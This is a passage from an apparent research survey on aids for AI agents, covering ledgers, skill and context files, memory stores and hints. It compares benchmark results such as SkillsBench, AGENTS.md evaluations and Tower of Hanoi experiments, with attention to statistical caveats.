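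All the PM-Bench scores come from repeated runs of a single simulated week, so a different week might rank the aids differently.

### A scratchpad that agents rarely opened

In these experiments, the software put the notes in front of the agent or required it to write them. An agent that can choose may not take notes. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents 532 tedious web tasks, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts. For 169 tasks that require a lot of memory, the researchers gave agents the address of a scratchpad page and suggested using it if there was a lot to keep track of.

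GPT-5 used the page in 12 of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 29. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.9%, or four tasks, and Gemini's rose from 35.5% to 38.5%, or five tasks. Neither change was significant. An aid that an agent uses in 7% of tasks can hardly change its average score, so the test shows that offering the page didn't help, but it is weak evidence about the value of the notes. Agents sometimes opened the page for no reason or went on to unrelated pages afterwards.

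People in the reminder experiments, by contrast, set more reminders than they needed. The agents had less practice with their aid and no record of how often they forgot things. Using it also took them more effort, since they had to leave the page they were working on and use up some of their limited steps.

Miyai and colleagues also compared two agent programs. BrowserGym writes out what it needs to remember at every step, while AgentOccam relies on summaries by default, with notes optional. BrowserGym did better on the memory-heavy tasks. This fits the idea that required notes work better than optional ones, but the programs also differ in other ways, including which actions they can take.

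### Does it matter who writes the record?

In the purchasing project, Zhang and colleagues also told Qwen3-235B, running without reasoning, to keep its own ledger. The agent wrote short lines marking steps as done, cancelled or still to do, and the software showed them at every turn in place of the checklist. Nobody checked the ledger for mistakes, but the agent still completed 70% of ten-step episodes with it, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. With fifteen steps, the figures were 79% and 59%.

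Much of this advantage may come from the scoring. When an agent declines to repeat a step, it sometimes quotes the step's code and the new work-order number, and the main scoring counts this as carrying out the step. Under a more lenient scoring that recognizes such refusals, the ledger was only slightly ahead of the checklist, at 81% to 79% with ten steps and 80% to 77% with fifteen. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with real tools, where quoting a code cannot count as an action. The checklist raised Qwen3-235B's success from 34% to 62% in that version, but they did not try the ledger there.

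If the advantage is real, one possible explanation is that the ledger works as a small scratchpad. The agent has to decide that a step is done before writing it down, and without reasoning it has few other places to make that decision. This would fit the file-lock results, where the model's own reasoning worked far better than a correct table. If so, the ledger should lose most of its advantage once the agent reasons at every turn, but nobody has tested this.

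Zhang and colleagues suggest that a status line is a kind of commitment that the agent rereads on the next turn. The ledger's failures count against this. In 44 of the 46 cases where the agent repeated a step on the turn when the user mentioned it, its own ledger already marked that step as done. In the file-lock experiment, Qwen3-8B also followed reasoning written for a different history about as readily as reasoning written for its current one. A person may remember something because they wrote it down, but for a model, who wrote a note can matter only through the note's content and wording.

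The wording seems to matter. In the replayed moments, rewriting the agent's record of a finished step as ordinary prose made the agent repeat the step more often, although the information was the same. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they added a memory system to the full transcript. A system that retrieved earlier exchanges word for word raised success on ten-step episodes from 38% to 67%, while one that paraphrased them reached 43%. A ledger may likewise work better in the agent's own format.

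A self-written record also has to be complete. On PM-Bench, both models did worse with the agent's own list than with the record kept by the software. The list could hold only five items, and Zhang and colleagues think it missed updates that the software caught. In the purchasing project, by contrast, the agent could mark off each step as it went.

The file-lock and purchasing experiments tested different things. The first compared a table with fresh reasoning, which includes a plan. The second compared two lists of statuses, but only one group of agents had to write anything. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers could show one copy of an agent the ledger that another copy had written in an identical episode. If the copy that only read the ledger did as well as the one that wrote it, the benefit would come from the text, and if it did worse, from the act of writing.

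## Files of instructions and memories carried between tasks

Ledgers and scratchpads last for a single task, but developers also give agents text that carries over from one task to the next. A context file describes a project, a skill file explains how to do a type of task, and a memory store keeps facts from earlier sessions. Unlike a note that repeats the conversation, such text can contain information that is otherwise unavailable to the model. Findings about the value of these files conflict, largely because only some of the files contain such information.

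### How the text reaches the model

A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in the main folder of a software project, and the agent reads all of it at the start of every task. It typically contains an overview of the folders, the commands for installing and testing the program, and rules about style. Most agent programs have a command that makes the model write the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with a context file. The files written by developers in the study averaged 641 words.

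A skill file, named SKILL.md, loads in stages. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent first sees only the name and a short description of each installed skill. If a skill looks useful, the agent loads its full instructions and can then open any scripts or reference documents stored with them. An agent with fifty skills therefore starts each task with fifty short descriptions in its context window instead of fifty full sets of instructions, but it may never open a skill that has a poor description. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills and found a median SKILL.md length of roughly 1,200 tokens.

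With a memory store, software saves information after each session and inserts some of it into the context window at the start of the next. There are several common designs:

- Full replay inserts the transcripts of all earlier sessions.
- Retrieval saves passages and inserts the ones closest in meaning to the current request.
- A running summary is a single text that a model rewrites after every session.
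- A fact store keeps entries such as a customer's address and overwrites an entry when its value changes.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured the cost of memory on simple customer-support tasks. An average session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with a fact store and $0.00126 with full replay of past sessions. The histories were at most six sessions long, and full replay would cost more as they grew longer.

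Context files and skill files take up little room in a window of up to a million tokens, but they can still make an agent more expensive to run if they cause it to do more work.

### Skill files from people and from the agents themselves

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields. The tasks include identifying river stations at risk of flooding and comparing hedge funds' official filings, and a program checks each result. Contributors supplied skills for each type of task but could not include the answer to a specific task. The task instructions never mention the skills. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent program, three times on each task. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

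On the flood task, agents without the skill improvised their statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Agents with the skill, which specified the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the exact function calls, succeeded 68.5% of the time. The gain from skills was largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialized procedures that are rare in training data.

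Three of the agents also wrote their own skill files. One copy of each agent read the task and wrote the files without solving it, and a fresh copy then attempted the task with only those files to help.

| Agent | No skill files | Files the agent wrote | Files from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
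| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Files written by people raised the agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while files the agents wrote themselves lowered their scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. These figures come from the latest version of the study, and the first version reported a smaller drop.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in a few runs with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened or mentioned its own files. Claude Code wrote its files and worked on the task in the same run, and on one task it spent the whole run writing them and delivered no solution.

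When an agent did use its own files, it sometimes followed confidently worded mistakes. In a task to find the mass of a scanned object, the agent's file stated as fact that the scan was in millimetres and included a script that applied the conversion, so the answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written file contained a warning against this assumption. But the benchmark's checker now also accepts the millimetre reading, so it was at least a reasonable guess.

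These explanations are incomplete. If an agent never opens a file, the file's content can't make it do worse than it would with no file. A few runs were also missing, which could account for at most about three points of the loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing instructions in advance didn't help, but weaker evidence that the instructions themselves did harm.

The reported gains from files written by people are probably larger than a typical user would see, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter for quality. Some of the most helpful skills also specified the exact file format or property that the checker tested, so part of the benefit may come from knowing what would be tested.

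### How long a skill file should be

Shorter skill files were associated with larger gains in SkillsBench. Success rose by 19.0 points on the quarter of tasks with the shortest instructions, 21.5 points on the next quarter, 14.5 points on tasks with longer instructions, and only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest. Gains were also larger on tasks with one to three skills (18 to 19 points) than on tasks with four or more (10.1 points).

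This doesn't show that cutting a long file would improve it, because the short and long files belonged to different tasks. Tasks that seem to need a very long file may be ones where no file helps much.

In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two layouts of the same knowledge. They rewrote the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks both as one flat file and as a short main file that pointed to supporting documents. GPT-5.4 attempted each task five times.

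| Skill | Success rate | Different skill files opened per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | – | $2.05 |
| One flat file | 42.0% | 1.18 | $1.28 |
| Short file with supporting documents | 46.1% | 3.85 | $1.31 |

With the split layout, the agent opened more files and returned to them later in the task, but the 4.1-point difference in success is within the 6.0-point margin of error. Both layouts cost much less per success than having no skill, because the agent spent less on failed attempts.

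### Context files for software projects

Context files have had much less effect than skill files. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects that had no context file, and on 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Each agent tried each task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. It also tried each of the 138 tasks with the developers' file.

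On the less familiar projects, the agents solved about 60% of the tasks without a file, 58% with a generated file and 62% with the developers' file. Neither kind of file differed significantly from having none (p = 0.37 for generated files and 0.21 for developers' files). Developers' files did better than generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons and would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the well-known projects, the success rate was half a percentage point lower with generated files than without a file, which was also not significant.

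Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the others, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files changed what the agents did. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and OpenAI's models spent more tokens on reasoning. The length of the file had no clear effect on success or cost, so the extra cost probably came from carrying out the instructions rather than reading them. The folder overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

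Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects and Codex attempted 17, three times in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Context file always in view | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documents to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

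The study is small, and Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Its examination of solutions that failed only a few tests is more informative. In one, the agent had to make a program renew its login token before the token expired. The agent instead wrote code that tried again after a login failed, and this code passed 109 tests and failed one. Khatri concludes that such failures come from how the agent implements the solution rather than from a lack of knowledge about the project.

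Khatri then reran the two failures that a context file seemed most likely to fix. The project's real file fixed neither. On the login task, Claude Code succeeded in two of three runs without the file and in one of three with it.

The line between implementation and knowledge is less clear than this suggests. A file with the instruction "renew tokens before they expire" would have supplied the missing design choice, just as the flood skill supplied the right distribution. Khatri tested only general files, not task-specific ones, and notes that a file might still help if it contains a fact the agent can't infer.

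One file did contain a useful fact, a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. It didn't solve more tasks, and the comparison covers only five tasks that Khatri analysed after seeing the results. Codex's speed didn't change.

### Why the findings differ

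An agent working on a software project can read the code, the tests and the existing documentation, so a context file that summarizes them adds little. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the rest of the documentation after generating the context files. Generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This supports the explanation, but the gain was small and they did not report whether it was statistically significant.

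The best skills in SkillsBench, by contrast, contained procedures that were not in the task's folder and that the model did not reliably apply on its own. The benchmark is also biased towards such skills, because reviewers accepted a task only if its skills made the task easier.

Timing may also matter, because an agent loads a skill when it matches the current task but gets the whole context file every time, even if little of it applies. The type of work explains less of the difference, since skills still added 11.6 points on SkillsBench's software tasks.

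The studies of context files also measured only whether the finished code passed its tests. A developer may write the file so that the agent uses the team's tools and follows its conventions. The agents largely followed such instructions, but test scores don't measure this.

### Skill files that improve through testing

Agents can write good skill files if they get to test them. Tao and colleagues started from a template with no advice about the task. One agent attempted practice tasks with the current skill file. Another studied the record of those attempts, rewrote the file and tested the new version. A separate reviewer rejected versions that made no substantive changes or that the agent never loaded. Each skill could have up to four new versions.

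The instructions for this process were themselves a skill file, so the agent could revise them in the same way. Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

| Skill file | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent in advance | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved through testing | 55.9% |
| Improved through testing, with revised instructions for the process | 60.7% |

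The best automatically generated files also beat human-written files with a different model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with a different agent program (56.9% against 53.3%). Human-written files were better in some fields, including cybersecurity and natural science. The automatically generated files had their largest lead in mathematics (92% against 40%), but on only five tasks.

In one task, the agent must export the parts of a three-dimensional scene. With the template, it failed every time. During practice, the individual parts were correct, but the files combining them failed a geometry check. The improving agent found that the export ignored where each group of parts sat in the scene. It added a script that handled this and explained the rule in the skill file. The agent then succeeded in all five test runs.

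The rule came from the program that generated the correct answers for the practice task. The improving agent could read the tests and reference solutions for the practice tasks, while the agents that wrote their own files in SkillsBench had only the task and its working files. Tao and colleagues did not separate the benefit of repeated testing from that of seeing the solutions.

The SkillsBench result therefore supports only the claim that a model gains little from writing down in advance what it already knows or guesses. A model can still write a useful file once tests and solutions have given it information it lacked. Improving one skill this way took an average of 8.7 million input tokens, most of them billed at the lower price for repeated text.

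Results are less encouraging when the file covers everyday work in a single project. Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, took changes that developers had made to three Kotlin projects, undid them and asked an agent to make them again. They used two existing methods to improve a skill file for each project. Their score compares each attempt with the same agent's attempt without advice, so 50% means the file made no difference. The files averaged 54.9% with one method and 50.1% with the other. Neither gain was significant, with only 20 to 26 test tasks per project. The six improvement runs cost about $2,000 in total.

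Kozyrev and colleagues first took each practice task from the version of the project in which the change was originally made. The resulting skill files described folders and functions that no longer existed, and the agent failed tasks because it followed this outdated advice. The team fixed this by setting all the tasks in one recent version.

A developer from one of the projects also read the finished files and found that both contained knowledge people normally get only by working on the project, along with general advice the agent didn't need. With either file, the agent finished two open problems in that project in less than half the time.

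### Memories of earlier sessions

A memory store can give a model information from earlier sessions that are no longer in its context window. Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested three memory systems on 40 shopping tasks. Each task had six linked steps, and the model could learn about earlier steps only through its memory.

Without memory, the models completed an average of 23.8% of the steps. The average rose to 31.6% with the memory system Mem0 and to 31.1% with another, Hindsight. A third, Acontext, gave a smaller gain that was not significant. Very few runs completed all six steps under any condition.

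Acontext retrieved the most records, but the models' answers had the least in common with what it retrieved. Among the models, GPT-5.5 gained the most from memory, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had no reliable gain. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave all these scores, and no one checked them against human judgements.

Mishra and Mishra designed tasks that an agent could not complete without a fact from an earlier session. In the hardest version, the fact later changed. For example, a customer might agree to one refund amount and then settle on another, and the agent has to pay the second. The table shows average success on these tasks across customer support, computer operations and personal assistance.

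| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 72% | 58% | 48% |
| Running summary | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Fact store | 90% | 97% | 91% |

Retrieval did worst because the old and new amounts are about equally similar to the request, so the software may insert both with nothing to show which is newer. The model drops the old amount when it rewrites a summary, and a fact store replaces the old amount with the new one. Full replay keeps both amounts in their original order, so the model can see which came last.

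Retrieval was also unreliable. For the same model and type of task, its success rate ranged from 45% to 90% across repeated experiments. Even Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, succeeded on only 75% of the customer-support tasks with retrieval, compared with 100% with either the summary or the fact store.

In an initial experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, combining retrieval with a fact store did worse on changed facts than the fact store alone in all three areas, because retrieval brought back the old values. When Mishra and Mishra deliberately added stale records, the combination's success also fell the most, by 25 points at the higher rate of contamination.

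How the history is summarized can matter more than the choice of design. An early version shortened the history by cutting off text, and it almost always failed on facts that had changed. When a model wrote the summary instead, the success rate rose to 70–100%.

A correct memory is useful only if the agent acts on it. Retrieval supplied the latest value in 55 sessions of the initial experiment, but the agent used it in only 30 of them. The true number may be slightly higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

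A more capable model may also have a good reason not to act. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the customer-support tasks with full replay, while the other models had perfect scores. It quoted the remembered refund correctly but then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the amount was the customer's own statement. A real company might want the model to ask, but it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

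## Hints that name a pattern or a method

Context files and skill files contain advice that someone wrote before the task came up. A pattern hint is usually more specific. People may get stuck because they do not know the method, because they know it but do not realize that it applies, or because they cannot carry it out. Naming the method can help in the first two cases but not in the third.

### The general and the tumour

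Psychologists have long studied hints with a puzzle devised by Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten finds this solution without help.

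In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave people a story with the same structure as the tumour problem before they tried to solve it. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general therefore sends small groups down many roads at once to meet at the fortress. In one experiment, participants memorized this story along with two unrelated ones and then tried the tumour problem. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help, 92% found the solution, compared with only 20% without that remark.

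The remark didn't mention rays or tumours, or identify the story. Most participants evidently had the method in memory and could apply it, but didn't notice that it was relevant.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak later tested whether stating the principle helps. Adding a sentence about dividing a force and bringing it together did not help people who had read only one story, but a similar sentence helped people a lot if they had read two stories with the same structure. A general principle may therefore do little for someone who has not seen enough examples to recognize where it applies.

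### Learning the rules of a matrix

People also benefit from learning which rules to look for in Raven's matrices. In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Carpenter, Just and Shell found that a handful of rule types covers nearly all the advanced puzzles. For example, a feature may stay constant along a row, grow step by step, or take three different values in each row. Schneider and colleagues taught such rules in a short video before a matrix test and reported that this increased scores (*Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video increases test scores*, 2020).

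Hard matrix puzzles remain difficult for people who know the rules, because each puzzle combines several of them. The solver has to work out which shapes each rule applies to and remember one partial result while finding the next. *How knowing the rules affects solving the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices Test* (Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn, 2015) found that working memory capacity still strongly predicted how well participants did when they were given the rules in advance.

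A similar list of rules did not significantly help the models in the NeuroCognition study, possibly because they already knew the rules. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, when asked about Raven's matrices, described the test and made up a sample puzzle. A list of common rules may add little for such a model, just as a reminder that one of three stories is relevant adds little for someone who is already trying all three.

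### Early experiments with models

Gendron and colleagues also tested solved examples as hints. In their puzzles, a hidden function turns one list of numbers into another, and the model has to work out the function from four examples. One function returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so it turns 3, 8, 4, 6, 1, 5, 7, 0 into 4, 8, 3, 4, 1, 7.

Each hint was a solved puzzle from a separate set, including the code for its function. GPT-4's accuracy did not change noticeably. GPT-3.5's rose from 30.1% to 35.5% with one hint, a gain of about 14 puzzles out of 250, and did not rise further with more hints. Gendron and colleagues conclude that the models understood the task but that it was too hard for them. The hints showed what a solution looks like but didn't identify the function in the puzzle being solved, so the experiment didn't test whether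 the models could apply the right function if someone named it.

More specific hints did not always help either. Ahrabian, Sourati and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, gave two early models that could read images, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, 50 visual puzzles with three kinds of hint:

- General hints described common strategies for such puzzles.
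- Puzzle-specific hints pointed to the reasoning that a particular puzzle needed.
- Corrective hints came after the model's first attempt and addressed its most obvious mistake.

General and puzzle-specific hints worsened both the models' reasoning and their answers, but corrective hints improved performance by up to 100%. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the models approached the puzzles differently from people, so hints about the human approach disrupted their reasoning, while corrections fitted the solutions they had already begun.

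But corrective hints have other advantages. They come from someone who knows the answer and has read the model's reasoning, they reveal that something in the first attempt was wrong, and they allow a second attempt. *EYE-Q*, a set of 1,343 pictures that each stand for a word or phrase, gives an idea of how much the last two help. Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) told six models only that their answer was wrong and let them try again up to twice. Average accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.6%, a relative gain of about a third. The retry could therefore explain some of the benefit of corrective hints, though probably not all of a 100% improvement.

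Najar and colleagues also tried revealing a random quarter of the letters in the answer, which raised the models' average accuracy to 18.1% with a single attempt. These letters narrow down the answer but give no information about how to interpret the picture. The low accuracy even with this hint suggests that the models had usually misread the picture rather than just missed the exact wording.

### Hints in mathematics and brainteasers

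In mathematics, a hint can name the method in a few words. Someone finding the coefficient of *x*⁸ in the expansion of (*x* − 1)⁹ might be told to use the binomial theorem, but still has to apply it correctly. Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024) tested hints like this in *Give me a hint*, using 11 models and 700 competition problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the hints after seeing each question and its final answer. The researchers also tried deliberately misleading hints and hints that belonged to a different problem.

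| Type of model | No hint | Correct hint | Misleading hint | Hint for another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2 billion parameters) | 33.1% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| Base | 53.9% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 28.7% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 54.7% | 56.0% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| Trained for mathematics | 61.8% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Commercial | 66.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 69.3% |

Correct hints added 2.6 percentage points on average. They helped every type of model except base models, which have learned only to continue text. Agrawal and colleagues think that base models follow instructions too poorly to use a hint.

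Correct hints helped the commercial models most, raising their scores by 5 points, but hints for the wrong problem also raised them by 2.4 points. Such hints are very unlikely to have helped the models solve the problem, so as much as half of the gain from correct hints could be due to chance or to some other effect of the longer prompt. Misleading hints usually lowered scores by more than correct hints raised them. For models trained for mathematics, for example, misleading hints lowered scores by 6 points, compared with a gain of 3 from correct hints.

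Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, found gains of a similar size with hints written by people. They collected difficult mathematics and logic puzzles from the website Braingle and wrote hints for those that had none. Hints raised scores in 12 of 14 comparisons across seven models, by an average of 2.0 points on mathematics and 3.5 on logic. With hints, OpenAI's o3 rose from 79.6% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 68.4% to 70.0% on logic. On the 50 hardest mathematics puzzles, it scored 66% with or without a hint.

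The hints also made the models resort less often to trying every possibility, according to o3, which judged the solutions. This matters for larger problems, where exhaustive search would take too long.

A model may also fail to identify the most useful piece of information. Han and colleagues describe a puzzle in which o3 had to find a six-digit number from several clues. The longest clue involved adding the number to five rearrangements of itself. Across the six numbers, each digit appears once in every position, so the total is always 111,111 times the sum of the digits. Someone who notices this can rule out most candidates immediately. But o3 left the clue until last, wrote out all six numbers and added them up.

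### An algorithm that did not help

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-debated experiment in which reasoning models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle when they were given the full method and only had to carry it out.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. The same method works for each smaller stack. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

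Without the algorithm, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and almost always failed with eight or more. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks as before. The same happened with a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers. The researchers found this surprising because devising a method should take much more work than following one. They conclude that reasoning models are poor at carrying out exact logical steps.

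Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models may have failed only because they had to write out such long answers. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the original experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens left room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. The failures began well below that size, and Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's test, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

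Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, nearly always wrote a correct program, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely.

Later work makes the output limit a less likely explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) set a limit of 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and no answer reached it. Models could still have cut their answers short before the limit. But an attempt published in *BeyondBench* (2025) failed through an ordinary mistake. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to move seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put a large disk on a smaller one. The model continued with illegal moves and wrote at move 63 that it had finished.

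Small error rates add up over many moves. The table shows how often a solver would complete the puzzle if each move had the same chance of being right and no mistake could be undone.

| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost never | 2% |

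A solver that makes occasional slips will therefore appear to fail suddenly at a certain size, even if it knows the method perfectly. But a constant rate of slips doesn't fully explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The models also reasoned for less time as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed. They may have become less careful when a full solution looked too long.

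Both sides' results fit the view that the models already knew the algorithm. It appears in many programming textbooks, and the models could write it as code without help, so giving it to them told them nothing new. They needed help carrying it out, which a computer could have provided by running their program, as in the experiments by Tong and colleagues.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original study had no solution, an error unrelated to the algorithm.

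### Taking away the puzzle author's hints

The most recent test of hints uses much stronger models. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems for others to solve. The person who posts a puzzle normally knows the answer and may add hints. In an invented example, someone posting a cipher might add "think of a Roman emperor" to suggest the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

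The researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 text-only puzzles, 40 of which had hints, first as posted and then with the hints removed. Without the hints, accuracy on those 40 puzzles fell by 10.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. These effects are large, but the sample is small. The table converts the published percentages into counts and leaves out the few puzzles on which a run failed for technical reasons.

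| Model and puzzles | Puzzles | Solved in first run | Solved in second run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one hint | 21 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two or more hints | 17 | 11 | 7 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, no hints to remove | 209 | 164 | 167 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one hint | 21 | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two or more hints | 19 | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no hints to remove | 214 | 148 | 147 | −1 |

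Without hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 fewer of 38 puzzles, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 6 fewer of 40. All but one of these losses came from puzzles with at least two hints.

The models saw the same text in both runs for the puzzles without hints, so any change in those results is random variation. Accuracy on these puzzles changed by at most 1.4 points, but Sharma and colleagues note that 9 to 13 of them changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Such changes largely cancel out over 200 puzzles but not over 40. At that rate, about four of the 40 puzzles with hints would change by chance, typically shifting the total by about two puzzles, or five points. A loss of 10.5 or 15.0 points should therefore be compared with a figure closer to five points than to 1.4.

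By this standard, the result for GPT-6.1 Sol is suggestive and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 is stronger. If every answer that changed got worse, p would be 0.125 for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 0.03 for Claude Opus 5.5. If some answers improved, both p-values would be higher. Both models lost accuracy, and the losses came from the same group of puzzles, which is reassuring. But the two results aren't independent, because the models attempted the same puzzles and tended to fail on the same ones.

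Several things could explain why only puzzles with two or more hints were affected. A second hint adds information, and people may make later hints more revealing when nobody has solved the puzzle. Someone who has seen other users' wrong guesses can also write a hint that corrects a specific misunderstanding, as the corrective hints for GPT-4V did. The benchmark doesn't classify hints by what they reveal, so some may have narrowed down the answer rather than suggested a method.

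### How much of the solution to reveal

Hints differ in how much of the work they leave to the solver. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) varied this amount continuously by showing models part of a worked solution. They showed either the beginning of the solution, up to a chosen point, or the solution with a random selection of its words covered. They reworded the solutions so that the final answer never appeared.

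Accuracy rose smoothly as the models saw more of the solution, even for models that scored almost zero without help. A larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

accuracy = σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *C* measures the size of the model or of its training run on a logarithmic scale, and *H* is the share of the solution the model sees. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the curve to the data. Because the formula adds *C* and *H* together, increasing *H* by *a*/*b* has the same effect as increasing *C* by one, which means ten times as much training computation or ten times as many parameters. If *a*/*b* were 0.2, for example, showing 20% of the solution would make up for a tenfold difference, and showing 40% would make up for a hundredfold difference. The full formula adds a floor and a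 ceiling, and its average error was about three percentage points.

When the hint was a solution with words covered at random, accuracy rose steadily as more words became visible, but when it was the beginning of the solution, accuracy hardly rose until the models could see most of the text. The opening of a solution often sets out the approach, so these models seem to have needed help with the later steps as well. When nearly all of the solution is shown, the model only has to complete the last step.

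*Hint Tuning* (2026) split chains of thought into short episodes and gave a model the first few as a hint. The model needed no hint for 36–50% of the problems, and a few episodes were enough for another 23–33%. The most important steps came early, which suggests that they mainly showed the model which approach to take. A model that can already do most of the work may need only that, while a weaker one needs to see the steps.

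The same paper found that longer hints did not steadily improve results on individual problems. For 68–75% of the problems, the model succeeded with a hint of one length and failed with a longer one. This is consistent with the smooth averages that van Adrichem and colleagues reported, because ups and downs on individual problems can cancel out across a whole test. Some of these ups and downs are also bound to be due to chance.

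### Hints that a model writes for itself

People who know the answer to a problem can often explain where someone went wrong. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether small language models can do this with their own mistakes. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, logic and common sense. After a wrong answer, each model saw its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint for its next attempt. Software rejected hints that contained the answer. The model then tried the question again with its hint.

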